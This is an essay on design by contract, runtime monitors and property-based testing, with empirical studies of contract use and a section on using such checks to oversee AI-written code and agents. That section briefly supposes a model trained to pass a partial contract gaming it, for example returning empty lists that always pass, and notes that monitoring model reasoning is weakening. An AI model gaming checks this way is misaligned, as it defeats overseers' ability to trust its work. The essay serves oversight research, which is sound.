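# What design by contract and runtime verification teach about overseeing AI

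## What are contracts and runtime verification, and why apply them to AI?

In design by contract, programmers state in the program itself what each piece of code requires before it runs and what it delivers when it finishes. The computer can check these statements while the program runs and report any that are false. In runtime verification, a related technique, a second program monitors the first as it runs and compares the sequence of events with a written rule. Design by contract dates from the mid-1980s, and runtime verification took its name from a workshop in 2001. Both are now relevant to overseeing artificial intelligence (AI) because AI systems write a great deal of code and carry out long tasks on their own, and people need ways to check work that they cannot follow line by line.

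### Who is at fault when a check fails

A program consists largely of routines, which are named pieces of code that other code can call. Bertrand Meyer (1992), in *Applying "Design by Contract"*, compared calling a routine to hiring a courier in Paris. The customer must hand over a package of at most 5 kilograms, with no dimension above 2 metres, and pay 100 francs. The courier must then deliver it within four hours, but has no obligation to a customer whose package exceeds the limits.

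The contract of a routine divides responsibility in the same way. The caller is responsible for the precondition, which must be true when it calls the routine, so a false precondition means a bug in the calling code. The routine is responsible for the postcondition, which must be true when it finishes, so a false postcondition means a bug in the routine. Meyer held that a condition belongs either in the precondition or in the ordinary code of the routine, "but never in both". Many textbooks of the time advised programmers to make every routine check everything, just in case, but Meyer thought this produced bloated programs with more places for things to go wrong.

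The last part of a contract, the class invariant, applies to objects, which bundle data with the routines that work on it. A class is the template for objects of one kind, and its invariant is a condition that must be true of each object before and after every call from outside the class. For example, an address book class might require each book's entries to be in alphabetical order. A routine may break the order briefly while inserting a name, but it must restore the order before it finishes. If it doesn't, the fault lies in the class's own code. Preconditions, postconditions and invariants are all built from assertions. An assertion is a single true-or-false check in the code that the computer evaluates when execution reaches it.

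The logic behind design by contract is older than the name. In 1967 Robert Floyd annotated points in a program with statements that had to be true whenever execution reached those points. Tony Hoare's rules of 1969 gave the idea its familiar form: if the precondition holds before a piece of code runs, and the code finishes, then the postcondition holds afterwards. Floyd and Hoare wanted to prove mathematically that programs were correct. Meyer, who credits them and Edsger Dijkstra, built the conditions into a working programming language, Eiffel, which first appeared in 1986. Eiffel programmers write preconditions after the word "require" and postconditions after "ensure", and a compiler setting determines which of these the program checks as it runs. The class invariant also comes from Hoare, though its use in object-oriented programming appears to have begun with Eiffel.

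### A contract for sorting

An obvious postcondition for a routine that sorts a list of numbers from smallest to largest is that the output is in order. Every correct output satisfies it, but a routine that ignored its input and always returned an empty list, or the list 1, 2, 3, would also pass every time. A contract that some wrong results also satisfy is called a partial contract.

Adding "and contains the same elements as the input" closes the gap, although the wording needs some care. Given the input 3, 1, 2, 1, the right output is 1, 1, 2, 3. If "the same elements" means only that the same numbers turn up somewhere, then 1, 2, 3 passes too, so the check has to count how often each number occurs. It also has to use the input as it stood when the routine began. Otherwise a routine could empty the input list, return an empty list and satisfy both clauses. (Eiffel has a keyword, "old",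 for values recorded on entry.) In a simplified Eiffel style, the whole contract looks like this:

```
sort (list)
    require
        any two elements of list can be compared
    do
        ... the sorting algorithm ...
    ensure
        the output is in order
        the output has the elements that list had on entry,
            each the same number of times
```

For any list of numbers, exactly one output now satisfies the contract. This makes it a strong contract, meaning one that determines the result completely or almost completely. A contract for sorting people by age is also strong, although it allows two people aged 40 to appear in either order.

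The contract doesn't describe how the sorting happens, so the same few lines can check the output of any of the dozens of known sorting algorithms, including some that are hard to follow.

### Running, testing and proving

Programmers can use this contract at different times, most directly while the program is in real use. Each time other code calls the sorting routine, the computer checks the precondition before the routine runs and the postcondition after it finishes. If either is false, the computer produces a violation, which is a report that a contract or a monitored rule was broken. These checks cover only the lists that users actually supply.

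Testing moves the check to before release. Every test needs a test oracle, which is whatever decides whether the result is right. The oracle is often a programmer who has worked out the expected answer by hand, which limits how many tests anyone will write. With a contract as the oracle, a tool can generate ten thousand random lists, run a sorting routine on them and report the failures. A test that checks a general property on many generated inputs is called a property-based test. *Contracts in Practice* (Estler, Furia and colleagues, 2012) points out that stronger postconditions and stronger preconditions affect testing differently. A stronger postcondition makes a routine easier to test for errors, because fewer wrong results pass. A stronger precondition makes the routine harder to test, because more of the generated calls are invalid, but it exposes more mistakes in the code that calls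 the routine.

Proof happens before the program runs. A verification tool analyzes the program text and tries to show that the postcondition holds for every permitted input, including those no tester would think of. This guarantee is much stronger, but much harder to get. Model checking, for example, considers all possible executions of a system, and the number of states can grow beyond what any computer can handle. Ahrendt, Artho and colleagues (2019) explain in *COST Action IC 1402 ArVI* that engineers therefore apply it to parts of a system or to simplified models, and that the real system may behave slightly differently from the model. A runtime check examines the real system, but only one execution at a time, so even a thousand clean runs don't guarantee that the next one will be clean.

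### Rules about sequences of events

Some rules are awkward to express as assertions. "Never read a file after closing it" is a rule about the order of events. A program might open a file, read it, close it, and then try to read it again in a distant routine. Each step may look fine by itself. An assertion checks the data available at one point in the code, so to enforce this rule a programmer would have to record that the file was closed and check that record before every read.

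Runtime verification checks the sequence of events in one execution of a program against a formal rule. A separate program called a monitor, often generated automatically from the rule, does the checking. *A Note on Runtime Verification of Concurrent Systems* (2025) describes the usual form of a monitor as an automaton, a simple machine that is always in one of several states and changes state as events arrive. For the file rule, the monitor needs only two ordinary states, "open" and "closed", plus an error state. A close event moves the monitor from open to closed. A read event in the closed state moves it to error, and the monitor reports a violation. It can check events live, while the program runs, or afterwards from a log.

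A monitor cannot always reach a verdict. Ahrendt and colleagues describe an approach in which a monitor considers every way the execution so far might continue. The verdict is "false" if every continuation breaks the rule, "true" if every continuation satisfies it, and "don't know" otherwise. For the file rule, one bad read makes the verdict "false", but a well-behaved program never gets a final "true" while it is still running, because it could misuse a file later. For a rule such as "the program eventually closes every file it opens", the monitor cannot even reach "false" while the program might keep running, because the program could still close the file later. Monitors are therefore much better suited to rules of the form "never do this" than to rules of the form "do this at some point", unless the rule comes with a deadline.

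Ahrendt and colleagues note that evaluating assertions at run time is technically a special case of runtime verification, but the two differ so much in practice that some researchers treat them as separate fields. Assertions can express rich conditions on data but little about a program's history, while the reverse is largely true of monitors.

### Checking work that one cannot judge

Contracts and monitors could help with AI oversight because a person who cannot judge an AI's work directly may still be able to state a check and run it. An engineer who asks a language model for a faster sorting routine may receive several hundred lines that nobody on the team fully understands. The engineer can still attach the contract above and run the routine on a million lists. Monitors suit AI agents, which are models that act through tools such as file systems, email and web browsers, because agents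 produce sequences of events. "Never delete a backup before its replacement has passed a test" is the same kind of rule as the earlier one about files. Researchers have already begun to place contracts on agents.

An alternative is for a person or another model to read the reasoning text that a model writes while it plans. But the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening.

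Whether external checks can do better depends on the generator-verifier gap, the difference between the effort of producing an answer and the effort of checking it. For example, finding the two prime factors of a very large number can take a huge amount of computation, but multiplying them to confirm the answer takes an instant. *The Future of Facts* (2026) connects the gap with the psychological finding that recognising something differs from recalling it, and with P versus NP, the open question in computer science of whether every problem whose solutions are quick to check is also quick to solve.

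The size of the gap depends on the task. For sorting, the gap in computing time is modest. A good general algorithm needs on the order of n log n comparisons to sort a list of n items, while checking the output takes n − 1 comparisons to confirm the order, plus a count of the elements. Checking reduces human effort more, since the contract is far easier to understand than an ingenious algorithm. For factual questions, a gap may be hard to find. *The Future of Facts* discusses a study that found none when the model Qwen-2 answered a standard set of such questions. It disputes that the gap is really absent there, and mentions other work in which models seemed better at generating than at verifying.

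Confusingly, AI researchers also use nearly the same name for a problem. *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) uses it for the shortfall that arises when a model can produce a correct answer but nobody manages to pick it out from the wrong ones. A wide gap in this sense means that the checks are not good enough, whereas a wide gap under the definition by effort helps an overseer.

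*Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) lists three requirements for a good enough check. Its acceptances must track the truth, it must take far less work than producing a candidate answer, and a system trained to get past it must not be able to do so systematically with false answers. The paper finds that such checks exist only in formally grounded domains such as program execution, mathematical proof and games with fixed rules. It also quantifies how much is lost with a weaker check. If someone generates N candidate answers and keeps the one that scores best on a check whose scores have correlation ρ with true quality, the expected gain in quality is ρ times the gain from a perfect check, however large N is. In a simulation with 4,096 candidates and a correlation of 0.5, selection achieved 50.2% of the gain from a perfect check.

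Contracts seem to fall on the favourable side of this line, because the computer executes them. Running a contract shows whether the output satisfied it, but not whether the contract captures the task. A computer can easily check that "the output is in order" and will never get the answer wrong, yet a model under pressure to pass that check could learn to return empty lists, which always pass. A partial contract may be good enough to catch a programmer's honest mistakes but still be a poor defence against a system that training has rewarded for passing.

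### What a check costs

Someone has to write each check, and it can be hard to get right. Sorting is about as well understood as any task in computing, yet its short contract took several repairs. A check is also code, so it can have bugs. Eiffel lets an assertion call ordinary functions, and Meyer warned that these must be of "unimpeachable quality", since a function that changes the program's data while checking it can cause the kind of error it was meant to catch.

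Running the check takes time and memory. On every call, the sorting contract has to copy the original list, go through the output and count the elements. The extra running time is called overhead and is usually given as a multiple of the unchecked time, so a program that takes one second without checks and three seconds with them runs at three times the unchecked time. In 1992, Eiffel checked only preconditions by default, partly because a programmer who trusts a mature library has more reason to suspect the new code that calls it. Ahrendt and colleagues judge that assertion checking is often too slow for software already in use and better suited to debugging.

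Engineers also have to investigate alarms. Meyer held that a violation is always the sign of a bug, but the bug may be in the contract. Suppose a programmer forgets about duplicates and writes that each number in the sorting routine's output must be larger than the one before it. The input 3, 1, 2, 1 then produces a violation even though the routine sorted it correctly, and someone has to find out why. The false-alarm rate is the share of inspected violations that are not real bugs. If engineers inspect ten violations and seven turn out to be harmless, the rate is 70%, even if a million other runs raised no alarm.

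## How many Eiffel, Java and C# programs contain contracts?

Almost every Eiffel program researchers have examined contains contracts. Among popular Java programs, the share ranges from zero to 91%, depending on what counts as a contract. There seems to be no comparable figure for C#, because researchers have looked only at projects they already knew used contracts.

### Eiffel

*Are Practitioners Writing Contracts?* (Chalin, 2006) reports the first large count. Chalin wanted to know whether programmers write contracts when their language offers them, and chose Eiffel because no other language in active use had both built-in contracts and enough code to sample. Chalin collected open-source projects that looked active, then advertised for volunteers in a newsletter and on mailing lists. Companies could take part without sharing their code, by running a script on it and uploading the counts.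 As a result, 55% of the lines were proprietary, although they came from only 5 of the 85 projects.

The sample contained 7.9 million lines. Assertions made up 5.0% of the lines, excluding blank lines, ordinary comments and descriptive headers. The figure was 4.2% for proprietary code, 5.8% for open-source projects and 6.7% for the libraries and samples that come with EiffelStudio, a commercial set of Eiffel programming tools. Only two projects had no assertions. About half the classes (52.4%) had none of their own, though some of these inherit contracts from the classes they extend. Contracts accounted for 97% of the assertion lines, and the rest were isolated checks in the middle of a routine.

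It is hard to know whether 5% is a lot. Chalin compared it with Tony Hoare's estimate that 1% of the lines in Microsoft Office were assertions, and with a survey in which practitioners' estimates averaged 3.2%, but the comparison is loose because both figures are estimates. Chalin also acknowledged that self-selection may have affected the result. Programmers who answer an advertisement about contracts may like them more than other Eiffel programmers do. This effect looks minor, since the volunteered proprietary code had fewer assertions than the open-source code, nearly all of which Chalin had picked. A more serious problem is that programmers who like contracts may choose Eiffel for that reason, and studying more Eiffel code can't show whether they do.

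About one in twenty of these assertion lines checked nothing, because Eiffel programmers can write a clause of a contract as a comment, which the computer ignores. Most of these comments were in postconditions. In one example from Chalin's paper, a routine takes any number of true-or-false values and determines whether exactly one is true. Its executable postcondition covers lists of zero, one and two values, and a comment gives the general rule. Chalin suggested that programmers resort to comments when a condition is too complex to express or too slow to check. If so, the missing checks are often the ones that would have made a partial contract strong.

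### Projects that had adopted contracts

Eight years later, Estler and colleagues, including Meyer, published a study of how contracts change as a project develops. They followed 21 open-source projects: eight in Eiffel, seven in C# and six in Java. The C# projects used Code Contracts, a Microsoft library. The Java projects used the Java Modeling Language (JML), in which programmers write contracts as specially formatted comments for separate tools to check. They analyzed about 7,700 revisions, or saved versions of the code. The revisions total 260 million lines, counting the same code again each time, while the latest versions total about 830,000.

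In 14 of the 21 projects, at least 35% of the public routines typically had a precondition, a postcondition or both. In seven projects the share was 50% or more. The paper's abstract gives a figure of over 33% for "most projects" and its introduction applies this to both routines and classes, but the detailed results support it only for routines. Only nine projects had invariants on a third or more of their classes, and in ten the share was 12% or less. The typical share of routines with contracts also varied a lot between projects in the same language, from 25% to 90% in Eiffel, 3% to 70% in C# and 2% to 56% in Java.

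These shares were fairly stable once a project matured. In three projects they fell as the code grew, partly because of large merges, and the researchers wondered whether "specification fatigue" also contributed.

Contracts changed much less often than code. In all 21 projects, more revisions changed some routine's code without changing its contract than changed a routine's code and contract together. The difference was smaller, but still clear, when the researchers left out routines that had no contract.

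Estler and colleagues saw this as a sign of good engineering, because programmers could change how a routine worked without changing what it guaranteed to its callers. They also argued that contracts cannot become badly outdated as other documentation does, because the computer would soon report violations. This is a good argument for contracts that specify the result. But many of the contracts in these projects only required some object to exist, and a contract like that will still hold after almost any rewrite, whether or not the new code works correctly.

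To enter the study, a project needed at least 30 revisions and contracts on at least 5% of its routines or classes. The researchers screened 44 projects that officially used JML, and only six met both conditions. Some of the other 38 may have failed because they had too few revisions, not too few contracts. Still, the result suggests that a project's being listed as a JML user was weak evidence that its programmers wrote many contracts.

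### Popular Java programs

In 2017, *Contracts in the Wild*, by Dietrich, Pearce and colleagues, instead counted contracts in popular programs. They took the top 200 projects on Maven Central, a public repository from which Java programmers download code, ranked by how many other projects depended on them. Removing those without Java source code left 176 programs in 6,934 versions.

Java has no built-in contracts, so the researchers searched for 25 techniques that can do a similar job. The simplest is a guard, an "if" statement that throws an exception (an error signal that interrupts the routine) when a condition fails. For example, a routine in the Colt library throws an exception if the caller gives it a probability below 0 or above 1. Java also has an "assert" keyword for assertions, and libraries such as Google's Guava supply precondition checks. Programmers can also attach annotations,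 labels such as "NonNull", to a routine's inputs or results, but these have no effect at run time unless another tool turns them into checks.

| Technique | Programs using it in any version | Share of the 176 | Uses in latest versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exceptions guarding a condition | 155 | 88% | 15,720 |
| Exceptions marking an unsupported operation | 122 | 69% | 3,084 |
| The "assert" keyword | 52 | 30% | 3,284 |
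| Spring's assertion library | 13 | 7% | 2,148 |
| Guava's precondition library | 6 | 3% | 1,188 |
| Apache Commons Validate library | 6 | 3% | 110 |
| JSR 305 annotations | 6 | 3% | 911 |
| Bean Validation annotations | 1 | 1% | 20 |

Of the 176 programs, 160 (91%) used at least one of these techniques. The search also covered JML's comments, but none of the programs used JML.

JML was rare elsewhere too. Soltani (2020), in *Exploring means to facilitate software debugging*, searched GitHub for projects that used particular contract libraries and found 8 with JML, 21 with Cofoja and 15 with Valid4j. GitHub hosted more than 96 million repositories in all languages at the time. Soltani identified JML projects by searching for one piece of text that imports a JML package. A project can write JML comments without importing anything, so the true number is surely higher than eight, but JML would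 still be rare unless the number were enormously higher.

The right figure for Java could be 91% or much lower, depending mainly on whether guards count as contracts. A guard enforces the same condition as a precondition, and when it fails, the exception points to the caller. But a guard is also ordinary code that the caller may come to rely on. Dietrich and colleagues found programs that used exceptions to return information, without implying that the caller had made a mistake. Java programmers have a practical reason to prefer guards, which always run. Java ignores "assert" unless someone switches the checks on when starting the program, and Oracle tells programmers not to use it to check the inputs of public routines.

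The count also missed some checks. The programmers of the library httpclient moved their checks into a small library of their own, which the search did not recognise. The counted number of contract elements (individual checks or annotations) therefore fell from 298 in the first version to 26 in the last, although a late version called the new library 584 times. Dietrich and colleagues found no general decline in contract use, and most programs that used contracts kept adding them roughly in line with their growth.

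Contracts are spread unevenly across programs, which a count of programs with at least one contract doesn't show. Dietrich and colleagues measured this with the Gini coefficient, which economists use for income inequality. It is 0 if every program has the same number of contract elements and approaches 1 if a single program has them all. They found a coefficient of 0.74. For example, it would also be 0.74 if 26 of every 100 programs had equal numbers of contract elements and the other 74 had none. For the "assert" keyword alone, the coefficient was 0.83. Several programs contained exactly one assertion, while the search library lucene-core had 1,000 of the 3,284.

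Part of this inequality reflects program size, since the coefficient compares raw counts and a large program has more of everything. The ratio of contract elements to methods (Java's name for routines) adjusts for size. In its latest version, the median program had about one contract element for every 43 methods (0.023 per method).

### Adopters and everyone else

Estler and colleagues measured how thoroughly people use contracts once they have adopted them, and found contracts on a third of all routines. Dietrich and colleagues measured how common contracts are among popular programs in general, and found one contract element for every 43 methods. The two results don't conflict, because a few people can use contracts heavily while most hardly use them.

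The dispute is over whether one can generalize from the devoted users to other programmers. In *New article*, a 2014 blog post announcing the results of the 21-project study, Meyer rejected the idea that contracts are only for special developers. Meyer wrote that programmers "apply them as a matter of course" where a language supports contracts, especially where they are built in.

A few weeks later, in AdaCore's *Studies of Contracts in Practice* (2014), Yannick Moy objected to the study's sample. AdaCore makes tools for Ada, a language that also has contracts, so it had no obvious reason to play down their popularity. Moy did a quick web search and concluded that active supporters of formal specification had developed 20 of the 21 projects. By this account, all eight Eiffel projects were libraries and tools from two firms that serve Eiffel programmers, and all six Java projects came from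 groups building tools for JML. Of the C# projects, four came from the Microsoft research group behind Code Contracts and two from a developer who had earlier written his own contract system. The remaining project was Shweet, a messaging application and the smallest project in the study. Typically, 10% of its routines had contracts, and none of its classes had an invariant.

Estler and colleagues had conceded part of this in the paper, acknowledging that several of the developers supported formal specification. They defended the choice by arguing that a study of good practice should look at competent practitioners. They also examined ten student projects in Eiffel and found several of the same trends on a smaller scale. The students were taking a software engineering course and had received good marks, so they weren't a random sample of programmers either.

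Moy's objection seems right to me as a matter of sampling, and Chalin's figures give a rough idea of how much it matters.

The Eiffel projects in the 21-project study resemble the code in which Chalin found the most assertions, at 6.7% of lines. Proprietary Eiffel code had 4.2%, so the sample probably overstates ordinary Eiffel use by about half. Even 4.2% supports Meyer's claim reasonably well for people who program in Eiffel, but the claim remains untested for people who would never have chosen the language. A fair test would need a language that offers contracts but that most users chose for other reasons.

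### Android apps

Kotlin comes a little closer to that test. Google has preferred it for Android apps since 2019, and its standard library includes the functions "require" and "check", which throw an exception if a condition is false. In *Contract Usage and Evolution in Android Mobile Applications* (2025), Ferreira, Mendes and colleagues counted contracts in 2,390 open-source apps, 1,767 mainly in Java and 623 in Kotlin. They searched for 248 constructs, using an extended version of the tool that Dietrich and colleagues had built.

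Assertions, counting "require" and "check", appeared in 38% of the Kotlin apps and 18% of the Java apps. Guarding exceptions appeared in 46% of the Kotlin apps and 45% of the Java apps, so Kotlin programmers were not simply using these functions in place of guards. The difference in assertions modestly supports Meyer's view that programmers use what the language gives them. However, the two groups of apps may differ in other ways, and using "require" is a much smaller step than writing a full contract. Separate precondition libraries were even rarer than in the earlier Java study, appearing in 24 Java apps (1.4%) and 4 Kotlin apps (0.6%).

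Annotations were by far the most common construct, with at least one in 69% of the Java apps and 88% of the Kotlin apps. This seems hard to reconcile with the paper's statement that most apps do not specify contracts. One explanation is that most apps use very few, since the median app had seven contract elements in its latest version. Another is that the category is too broad. It includes annotations that don't state a condition that could be true or false of a running program, such as "SuppressLint", which suppresses a warning from a code-checking tool, and "VisibleForTesting", which marks a routine as more accessible than it needs to be so that it can be tested.

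### Which conditions programmers write

The ratio of preconditions to postconditions matters for oversight because only postconditions check the work itself. This ratio varies widely between studies. The C# figures come from *Case Studies and Tools for Contract Specifications*, in which Schiller, Donohue and colleagues examined 90 open-source projects that used Code Contracts.

| Sample | Preconditions | Postconditions | Class invariants |
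|---|---|---|---|
| 85 Eiffel projects (share of assertion lines) | 50% | 40% | 7% |
| 90 C# projects using Code Contracts | 68% | 26% | 6% |
| 21 Java projects using Cofoja | 57% | 36% | 7% |
| 8 Java projects using JML | 24% | 35% | 7% |
| 176 popular Java programs, excluding "assert" | 99% | 0.5% | 0.4% |
| 1,767 Android apps in Java | 65% | 23% | 12% |
| 623 Android apps in Kotlin | 30% | 39% | 32% |

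Two of these rows need correcting because of how the researchers classified contracts. Dietrich and colleagues counted every guard as a precondition and left "assert" unclassified, so their 99% figure for preconditions is too high. But even if every "assert" were a postcondition, preconditions would still outnumber postconditions by almost seven to one.

The Kotlin row is more misleading. Ferreira and colleagues concluded that Kotlin programmers favour postconditions, but they classified any annotation on a routine as a postcondition. "SuppressLint" and "VisibleForTesting" make up just over half of the total, and without them preconditions far outnumber postconditions. Some of the remaining annotations, such as one requiring the caller to use a particular kind of thread, are really preconditions.

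Estler and colleagues found no general preference for preconditions or postconditions. Ten of their projects had more routines with preconditions, nine had more with postconditions and two had equal numbers. Large differences tended to follow the language. All six projects where clearly more routines had preconditions were in C# or Java, and three of the four where clearly more had postconditions were in Eiffel. Soltani took the high share of preconditions in several libraries as contradicting the finding of no general preference, but JML was an exception in Soltani's data. It looks as though committed users of contracts write both kinds, while most other programmers only check their inputs.

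Schiller and colleagues ran Daikon, a tool that monitors a running program and lists conditions that always seem to hold, and it listed more postconditions than preconditions. A shortage of possible postconditions therefore does not explain why programmers write more preconditions. Dietrich and colleagues suggest that developers of widely used libraries like preconditions because a failure shows at once that the caller is to blame, which saves them from dealing with the bug report. They also suggest that ordinary tests already check much of what postconditions would check.

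Most of the conditions are very simple. The most common by far is that a reference is not null, meaning that it points to an actual object. Chalin found such a check in 35% of Eiffel assertion lines. About three quarters of the contracts that Schiller and colleagues examined were basic checks that data was present, and AdaCore quotes their worry that null checks were "crowding out" application-specific conditions. In the Android apps, at least 81% of Java preconditions concerned null, compared with about 3% in Kotlin. Kotlin's compiler already rejects null unless the programmer explicitly allows it, so contracts rarely need to check for it. A low count of contracts can therefore mean that the language makes some of them unnecessary.

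The sorting contract from the previous section would be unusual in any of these collections because it needs a statement about every neighbouring pair of elements and a reference to the list as it was on entry. Estler and colleagues found that preconditions and postconditions almost never contained a "for all" or "there exists" expression, although programmers can put one inside a function that the contract calls. References to earlier values appeared in up to 39% of postconditions in some Eiffel projects, in at most 2–3% in the Java projects, and in almost none in the C# projects.

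## How do Python and Rust programmers use assertions and contracts?

Python and Rust both let programmers write assertions, but neither language has finished, built-in support for contracts. No published study seems to have counted contracts in either language as Chalin did for Eiffel and Dietrich and colleagues did for Java. The best evidence is about two related practices, property-based testing in Python and the verification of Rust's standard library.

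### Python's assert statement

A Python assertion is the word "assert" followed by a condition, such as `assert people > 0`. If the condition is false when that line runs, Python raises an exception, which normally stops the program. Unlike Java, Python checks assertions by default, but the option `-O`, for "optimize", removes them all. An assertion meant to reject negative payments therefore has no effect if someone starts the program with `-O`. As in Java, the usual advice is to reject bad input with guards and to keep assertions for conditions that only a bug could make false.

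The number of assertions in Python code is a poor measure of contract use, because programmers also use the assert statement to write tests. In pytest, the most popular Python testing framework, a typical test calls a function and asserts something about the result, so a project with thousands of assertions may just have a lot of tests.

### Contracts as an add-on

People have tried to bring contracts to Python since the 1990s. In *Design by Contract for Python*, Plösch (1997) took the idea from Eiffel but argued that a language like Python was better suited to the early, experimental stages of a project. In *PEP 316*, Way (2003) then proposed making contracts part of the language. (A PEP, or Python Enhancement Proposal, is the usual way to suggest a change to Python.) Programmers would have written preconditions and postconditions for functions, and invariants for classes and modules (files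 of code). The checks would typically have run only during debugging.

The proposal's status is "Deferred". When a programmer asked about it on a Python mailing list, Bethard (2007) replied in *status of Programming by Contract (PEP 316)?* that deferred proposals typically don't go in "any time soon, if ever". When the programmer suggested adding contracts to Python's standard library instead, Aahz (2007) answered in the same discussion that "libraries need to prove themselves useful before they get added".

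Contracts were thus left to independent libraries, including icontract and deal. Both use decorators, which are labels above a function that change how it behaves. Here is a function, with an icontract contract, that divides a sum of money in cents equally among several people:

```python
@icontract.require(lambda total: total >= 0)
@icontract.require(lambda people: people > 0)
@icontract.ensure(lambda total, people, result:
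                  0 <= total - result * people < people)
def share(total: int, people: int) -> int:
    return total // people
```

The postcondition, which follows "ensure", requires the number of cents left over to be at least zero and less than the number of people. If three people share 100 cents, a result of 33 passes because it leaves 1 cent. A result of 32 fails because it leaves 4 cents, enough to give everyone another, and 34 fails because it hands out more than there was. This is a strong contract because only one whole number passes for each combination of amount and number of people.

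Another tool, CrossHair, searches for inputs that break such a contract. It treats the inputs as unknowns, follows the paths execution could take, and uses a solver (a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions) to look for values that would make the postcondition false. It can find a failure that occurs for only one number in a billion, which random inputs would almost certainly miss, but it can run out of time on complicated code. CrossHair reads contracts written for icontract or deal, plain assertions, and the notation from Way's proposal.

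It is unclear how many programmers use any of these tools. In *Python Contract Decorators*, the developer of another contract library complained that the existing ones were broken, incomplete, "extremely heavy" or dependent on foreign syntax. This is a competitor's opinion, but it suggests that no library had become the obvious choice.

Pydantic, a validation library, may be the closest thing to a precondition that is widely used in Python. Programmers use it to describe the data a program accepts, for example that every order must have a quantity that is a positive whole number, and it rejects data that doesn't fit. The popular web framework FastAPI depends on Pydantic, so many programs include it even if their developers have never heard of design by contract. Pydantic mostly checks data arriving from outside the program, and by default it doesn't check whether a function computed the right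 answer.

### Property-based tests in Python

Hypothesis, the main Python library for property-based testing, lets a programmer move the postcondition from the program into a test. To test the function above, the programmer would have Hypothesis generate totals of at least 0 and groups of at least 1 person, and assert that the leftover is in the right range. The instructions for generating inputs replace the preconditions. Hypothesis tries 100 inputs by default, and when one fails, it searches for a simpler one that also fails.

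Few Python programmers write property-based tests. *Property-based testing in Python* (De Oliveira, Corgozinho and colleagues, 2027) cites a 2024 survey of more than 30,000 Python developers by the software company JetBrains, in which 4% mentioned Hypothesis and 53% mentioned pytest. De Koning (2025) found property-based tests relatively rare even in seven widely used projects, including the data-analysis library pandas. Many such tests still exist. In April 2026 the Hypothesis maintainers released a collection of 28,928 from 1,529 repositories.

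De Oliveira and colleagues found 7,612 property-based tests in 244 projects and classified a random sample of 367:

| What the test checks | Share of tests |
|---|---|
| The result matches a trusted implementation | 30% |
| Something stays the same, such as a list's length | 17% |
| A result that is hard to compute passes an easy check | 16% |
| An operation and its inverse restore the original value | 14% |
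| Different routes lead to the same result | 7% |
| Invalid input raises the expected exception | 5% |
| The program doesn't crash | 4% |
| The result stays within limits | 4% |
| Other | 2% |

Two researchers classified the tests separately and agreed only moderately, so small differences between the rows mean little. But most of these tests clearly check results. Contracts in ordinary programs mostly check that a reference isn't null, so property-based tests are closer to the postconditions Meyer had in mind. The most common kind compares results with those of a trusted implementation. It can be as strong as any contract because it checks the whole answer, but it only works if someone has already implemented the same thing.

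Generating the inputs appears to be a large part of the difficulty. It was the subject of 37% of 213 questions about Hypothesis on the programming forum Stack Overflow. The library's Ghostwriter tool writes tests from templates, but de Oliveira and colleagues judged that it could have produced only 18% of 203 real tests of the kinds it supports, and part of another 30%. Maaz, DeVoe and colleagues (2025), in *Agentic Property-Based Testing*, have since had an AI agent write property-based tests.

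### How many bugs the tests catch

Ravi and Coblenz (2025), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Property-Based Testing in Python*, collected 426 programs that use Hypothesis and sorted their tests into 12 categories. They then used mutation testing to measure how well the test suites of 40 projects caught bugs. In mutation testing, a tool makes small changes to a program, called mutations, such as replacing a plus with a minus, and the researchers see which ones make a test fail. On average, a property-based test found about 50 times as many mutations as a unit test, which typically checks a few examples chosen by hand.

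*Oracles That Cannot Fail* (Canedo, 2026) reports that, in total, unit tests found 1,365 of the 1,610 mutations that the suites detected, and property-based tests found 467. Unit tests found more in 32 of the 40 projects, property-based tests found more in 6, and the two tied in 2. These results are compatible with the ratio of 50 because projects contain far more unit tests than property-based tests. If the ratio applied to all the tests pooled together, there would be roughly 150 unit tests for every property-based test.

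The totals imply that property-based tests alone found 245 mutations, or 15% of those detected, which is a useful addition from so few tests. However, the ratio of 50 probably exaggerates their advantage, since one property-based test runs on many inputs and may take much longer to write. Programmers also choose where to use them, presumably favouring code with properties that are easy to state, so one property-based test might not replace the next 50 unit tests in a project.

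Running the tests for longer would have helped little. Ravi and Coblenz found that 76% of the mutations caught by property-based tests were caught within the first 20 inputs, and Canedo reports 96% within 350. Finding more bugs after that mostly requires testing a different property.

More surprisingly, simple tests that look for exceptions, check that an item is in a collection or check the type of a result were over 19 times more effective than other kinds of property-based test. This may be because mutations are crude. Deleting a line or reversing a comparison often makes a program crash or return the wrong type, which even a very partial contract will catch. A plausible but wrong answer would be harder to catch, and this is the case that matters most when a capable AI system writes the code.

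### A test that could not fail

In Canedo's own study, some properties looked demanding but missed important errors. The study concerns an air traffic control simulator in which aircraft waiting to land fly a racetrack-shaped pattern over a fixed point. In one bug, an aircraft flew a perfect racetrack 8.5 nautical miles away from the point. The simulator's existing property-based tests for these patterns all passed because they checked the order of the legs but never the aircraft's position.

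Canedo then wrote 12 sets of property-based tests and tried them on 366 mutations. The property-based tests alone found only 3 of the mutations, while the existing handwritten tests alone found 64. Per test, though, the property-based tests were 6 to 33 times as efficient as the handwritten ones.

The main cause Canedo identified was that some tests computed the expected answer with the code they were testing. One test checked that the racetrack's width was within 6% of the correct value. A mutation lowered the aircraft's speed from 230 to 200 knots, which made the racetrack 24% too narrow. But the test calculated the expected width with the simulator's own function, using the same wrong speed, so that width shrank too and the test passed. No amount of random input could have revealed the error. When Canedo took the expected value from published flight procedures instead, the tests caught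 8 more of the 46 mutations in that part of the program. Making the opposite change to a sound test elsewhere caused 4 of 19 mutations to go undetected.

These results come from one program by one author, so the numbers may not hold for other programs or authors. But the mechanism would be the same in any language, and in contracts as well as tests. For example, if a postcondition on `share`, the money-sharing function, called `share` again and compared the two results, it would pass however badly the function divided the money.

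### What Rust's types leave to contracts

The Rust compiler enforces many conditions that programmers in other languages have to write as contracts. An ordinary reference in Rust can't be null. If a value may be missing, its type shows this, and the programmer has to handle the missing case before using the value. A number of type `u32` can't be negative. Rust also gives every value a single owner, which lets the compiler enforce some rules about the order of events. A file closes when the program drops it, and the compiler rejects any later attempt to use it through the same variable. Ordinary Rust therefore largely enforces the rule "never read a file after closing it", which needs a monitor in many languages.

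Types are less convenient for conditions that relate one value to another, such as that an index must be smaller than the length of a list. They also seldom establish that a result is right. The money-sharing function illustrates the division of labour. This is how it looks with Rust's experimental contracts:

```rust
#![feature(contracts)]
use core::contracts::{ensures, requires};

#[requires(people > 0)]
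#[ensures(move |result| *result * people <= total
                     && total - *result * people < people)]
fn share(total: u32, people: u32) -> u32 {
    total / people
}
```

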